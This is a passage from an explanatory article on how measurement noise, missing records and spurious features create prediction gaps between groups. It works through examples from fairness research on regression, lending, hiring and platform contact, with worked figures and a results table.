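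Finally, nobody observes z. Khani and Liang accept that inferring it is hard, if not impossible, and say they assumed access to z to isolate the effect of noise. For a linear predictor, an auditor can work around this by using the group weight in place of residual CLD, provided the measurement works the same way for both groups. That condition is difficult to check. For example, if everyone in one group always scores a point too low on an exam, even repeated sittings will not reveal the error.

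### More data, separate lines and repeated measurement

Khani and Liang point out that neither collecting more data nor designing a separate predictor for each group removes the gaps. They suggest measuring the same features more than once, estimating the noise from the repeats, and correcting the predictor. They do not work through an example, so this section uses the green and orange groups as one. The figures that follow are calculated from the model, not measured in experiments.

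With a separate line for each group, the slope is 1/3 for green people and 1/2 for orange people, because orange people vary more, which makes their scores more informative. The average squared errors are 0.33 and 0.50. Both are slightly lower than with the group-aware line, which has one slope for everyone, but the gap between them hardly changes. Since z and the noise are normally distributed, these lines give the best possible predictions from one exam score and a group label, so the gap can shrink only if one group's predictions get worse.

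Repeated measurement makes it possible to recover the true slope. Suppose everyone sits the exam twice, with independent noise each time. A person's knowledge cancels out of the difference between the two scores, so the variance of that difference is twice the noise variance. Once the noise variance is known, the correction is

corrected slope = fitted slope × var(x) / (var(x) − var(u))

In the example, the group-blind slope is 8/11, var(x) is 11/3 and var(u) is 1, so the corrected slope is 1. The prediction is then the raw score, which leaves no gaps but has an average squared error of 1.00, larger than that of either fitted line.

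The corrected line is the right one for learning how knowledge affects grades, but it ignores the luck in high scores. People who score 6 in the example have an average target of about 5, so the corrected line overestimates them by 1. This is how it avoids a constraint that Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved for yes-or-no outcomes. Their result covers predictions that are calibrated overall, meaning that the people who receive a given prediction have that outcome on average. For these predictions,

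imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is a weighted average of how far predictions differ between groups among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted average of how far outcomes differ between groups among people with the same prediction. The last term is the difference between one group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of the people who do not. A fix that lowers accuracy while keeping overall calibration therefore increases the total unfairness. This rule does not apply to the corrected line, because it has a numerical target and gives up calibration. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict between balance and calibration does not always extend to numerical outcomes.

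Averaging the two exam scores is a better use of the second sitting. It halves the noise variance to 0.5, which helps regardless of which line one fits.

| Predictor | Squared error, green | Squared error, orange | Squared error, everyone | Residual SLD | Residual CLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, one exam | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Group-aware, one exam | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.80 |
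| Separate lines, one exam | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Corrected slope, one exam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Group-blind, average of two | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Group-aware, average of two | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Corrected slope, average of two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With three sittings, the corrected line would have an average squared error of 0.33 in both groups. It would be more accurate for both than the group-aware line with one sitting, and it would have no gaps. This assumes that the errors are independent from one sitting to the next. If a student does badly at every sitting because the exam is in their second language, averaging will not help.

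Where better measurement is impossible, one could change how the model learns. In *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021) developed two algorithms that reduced the difference in squared error between groups on five benchmark data sets without much loss of predictive power. One of them penalises a model if its internal features reveal a person's group to someone who already knows the true target. That penalty would not help the green and orange groups, because people with the same target there have the same z and the noise has the same distribution in both groups, so a group-blind model already avoids the penalty.

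### Removing the group label and other features

In the Stanford AI Lab post's hiring example, the cut-off that minimises mistakes is higher for a group with a lower mean skill. An employer can end up applying this cut-off without knowing its formula. When the post's code fits linear and logistic regressions to simulated applicants with a mean skill of −1, both give a cut-off of 1, the same value as the formula.

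The Stanford AI Lab post recommends improving the exam or bringing it closer to what the job requires. Averaging two exams would lower that cut-off from 1 to 0.5. An applicant with a true skill of 1 would then pass 76% of the time instead of 50%. For an equally skilled applicant from a group with a mean of 0, the pass rate would rise from 84% to 92%. If the exam cannot be improved, the post recommends adjusting the hiring process to account for the fact that the "optimal decision" is to discriminate, but it does not specify how. It also notes that an employer and a group may have different ideas of what counts as a mistake. A group with few role models in senior positions might lose more when an employer rejects a qualified member than when it hires an unqualified one.

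The obvious adjustment, deleting the group label, is often not enough, according to the Stanford AI Lab post. Real data sets usually contain other features that predict group membership, such as the name of a school. As long as the main features are noisy, inferring the group from these other features reduces the model's errors, so training favours using them.

Removing those features as well can cause new problems. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) cite their earlier result on feature noise as one known reason why deleting a feature can lower accuracy. They show that deletion can hurt some groups and help others even without noise. This happens when a model has fewer training examples than features, so that many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assume that training picks the set of these with the smallest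 sum of squares.

In one of their examples, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and a spurious feature s equals z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = z₃ = 0, s = 1 and a target of 2. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and the other features zero. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². Substituting the formula for s turns this into 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model now has the right weight for z₂, which it has never seen vary, and a worse weight for z₃ than if it had ignored s. Deleting s therefore hurts people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps people who differ mainly in z₃. (One sentence in the paper has these the wrong way round.)

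They found the same pattern when predicting whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but accuracy rose from 33% to 59% for people wearing only earrings and fell from 95% to 84% for people wearing both earrings and lipstick. In toxic comment detection, removing words for identity groups lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points on toxic comments containing the word "gay" and raised it by 19 points on non-toxic ones.

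More data helps with this problem, but not with feature noise. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can help too. Khani and Liang used the full model to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the earrings feature on these and the original examples. Its overall accuracy was 83.2%, almost as high as the full model's, and its accuracy for people wearing only earrings was 59%.

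### Better information for the group with the lower mean

Improving the exam for everyone narrows the gaps but does not close them until the noise is gone. In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Reich (2021) proposed collecting extra data only on the group with the lower mean, a strategy called "affirmative information". The paper builds on Aigner and Cain and does not cite the 2020 result, but it studies the same effect, in which predictions shrink toward a mean.

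Reich's lender predicts ability to repay from financial data. The data fully explain the average difference between the groups, so the group label would add nothing. Even so, a person with ability a gets an average score of

γa + (1 − γ) × group mean

where γ is the share of the variation in ability within the group that the score captures. Suppose the group means are −1 and 0 and γ is 0.5 in both groups. A person with an ability of 1 gets an average score of 0 in the lower group and 0.5 in the higher one. If better data raise γ to 0.8 in the lower group only, that person's average score rises to 0.6. Less able members of the group do worse, though. At an ability of −2, the average score falls from −1.5 to −1.8.

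Reich also proved that for creditworthy people in the lower group to have at least as good a chance of a loan as those in the higher group, either the lower group's share of approvals must exceed its share of creditworthy applicants, or the lender's decisions must be more accurate for the lower group. Affirmative action usually meets the first condition, and affirmative information the second.

Reich compared the two strategies on US survey data, predicting whether people had paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills. About 93% of people with more than a high school education had paid, compared with 89% of everyone else. The basic model used only assets, debt and income. For the less educated group, Reich added a much larger set of variables, including food security and family structure, which lowered the mean squared error from 0.098 to 0.092.

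At a fixed cut-off, affirmative action helped creditworthy people in the less educated group more than affirmative information did. But a lender forced to lower its cut-off for one group has a reason to raise cut-offs for everybody. When Reich let the simulated lender choose its most profitable cut-offs, affirmative information gave creditworthy people in both groups a better chance of a loan, except when defaults cost the lender little. The comparison left out the cost of the extra data. When a lender accepts nearly everyone, more accurate scores can also push people in the lower-scoring group below the cut-off.

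### Missing records, small samples and unequal noise

Official records are often less complete for some groups than for others. In the United States, government agencies can see the medical claims of people on public insurance but often not those of people with private insurance, and an unrecorded claim looks the same as no claim. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, modelled this by replacing true values with zero more often in one group. They cite the 2020 paper's claim that infinite noise can represent a missing feature, and note that this works only if the feature is missing for everyone.

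They found attenuation here too, but recovering the true slope did not close the gap between groups. In one test, they removed prior convictions from the records of defendants who were not African American. Training only on people with at least one recorded conviction recovered the true weights, because the simulated outcomes followed a straight line. But it also widened the gap in how often the model classed each group as high-risk. The uncorrected model had shifted some weight to related features with complete records, and the correction returned that weight to the conviction count, which was often wrong. Recovering the true slope closes the gaps in the 2020 model only because the noise there averages to zero and is the same for everyone.

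Leaving the feature out was no more reliable. Akpinar and colleagues trained a model on one county's birth records to predict which newborns child protective services would later remove from their families. When they blanked the behavioural health records of privately insured mothers, the model selected families on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, about 10% more often. Dropping those records for everyone reversed this disparity but increased the selection of Black families at strict cut-offs. In the test on defendants, however, combining estimates of the true weights with replacing the recorded zeros by each group's likely average reduced the gap considerably, with no visible loss of accuracy.

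Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, dropped the assumption of unlimited data. They studied one linear predictor used for two groups whose best-fitting lines differ, and found that estimating it from a limited sample can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. The more the two lines differ, the more it matters to collect similar numbers of people from each group, even if the designer cares more about one group.

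Their review of related work does not mention the 2020 paper, but feature noise is enough to create the situation they describe. The green and orange groups have the same true function, but the best prediction lines from a noisy exam are x/3 + 2/3 for green and x/2 + 2 for orange. A shared line fitted to a small sample would therefore have this uneven estimation error as well as the gap that remains with unlimited data.

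Noise that differs between groups can also make a system look fairer than it is. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that decide which users of a platform an AI agent should contact. Some users welcome contact and others do not, so the system scores how receptive each user is likely to be and selects those above a cut-off. The paper does not discuss the 2020 result, and it uses noisy measurements directly as scores, without fitting a line.

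Suppose receptivity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in some group, and the cut-off is 1.5. With perfect scores, the system contacts 7% of the group, and their average receptivity is 1.9. With a noise variance of 1, it contacts 14%, but their average receptivity is 1.1. Much of the extra contact goes to people who do not want it, even though the noise appears to narrow the gap if the group previously received less contact than others. Leshchikova and colleagues proved that this also happens when the total number of contacts is fixed, provided the cut-off is well above the group's average.

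Shrinking each score toward its group's mean, as Kelley's equation does, causes the opposite problem. The noisier group's estimates bunch together, and in this example fewer than 2% of its members would pass the cut-off.

In survey data from 2,499 users of a dating platform, the noise was nearly equal for men and women but differed by 7.5% between the two language versions of the survey. Women were less receptive on average. Even if the noise were equal, contacting a tenth of each group would give the less receptive group about 1.7 times as much unwanted contact per person.
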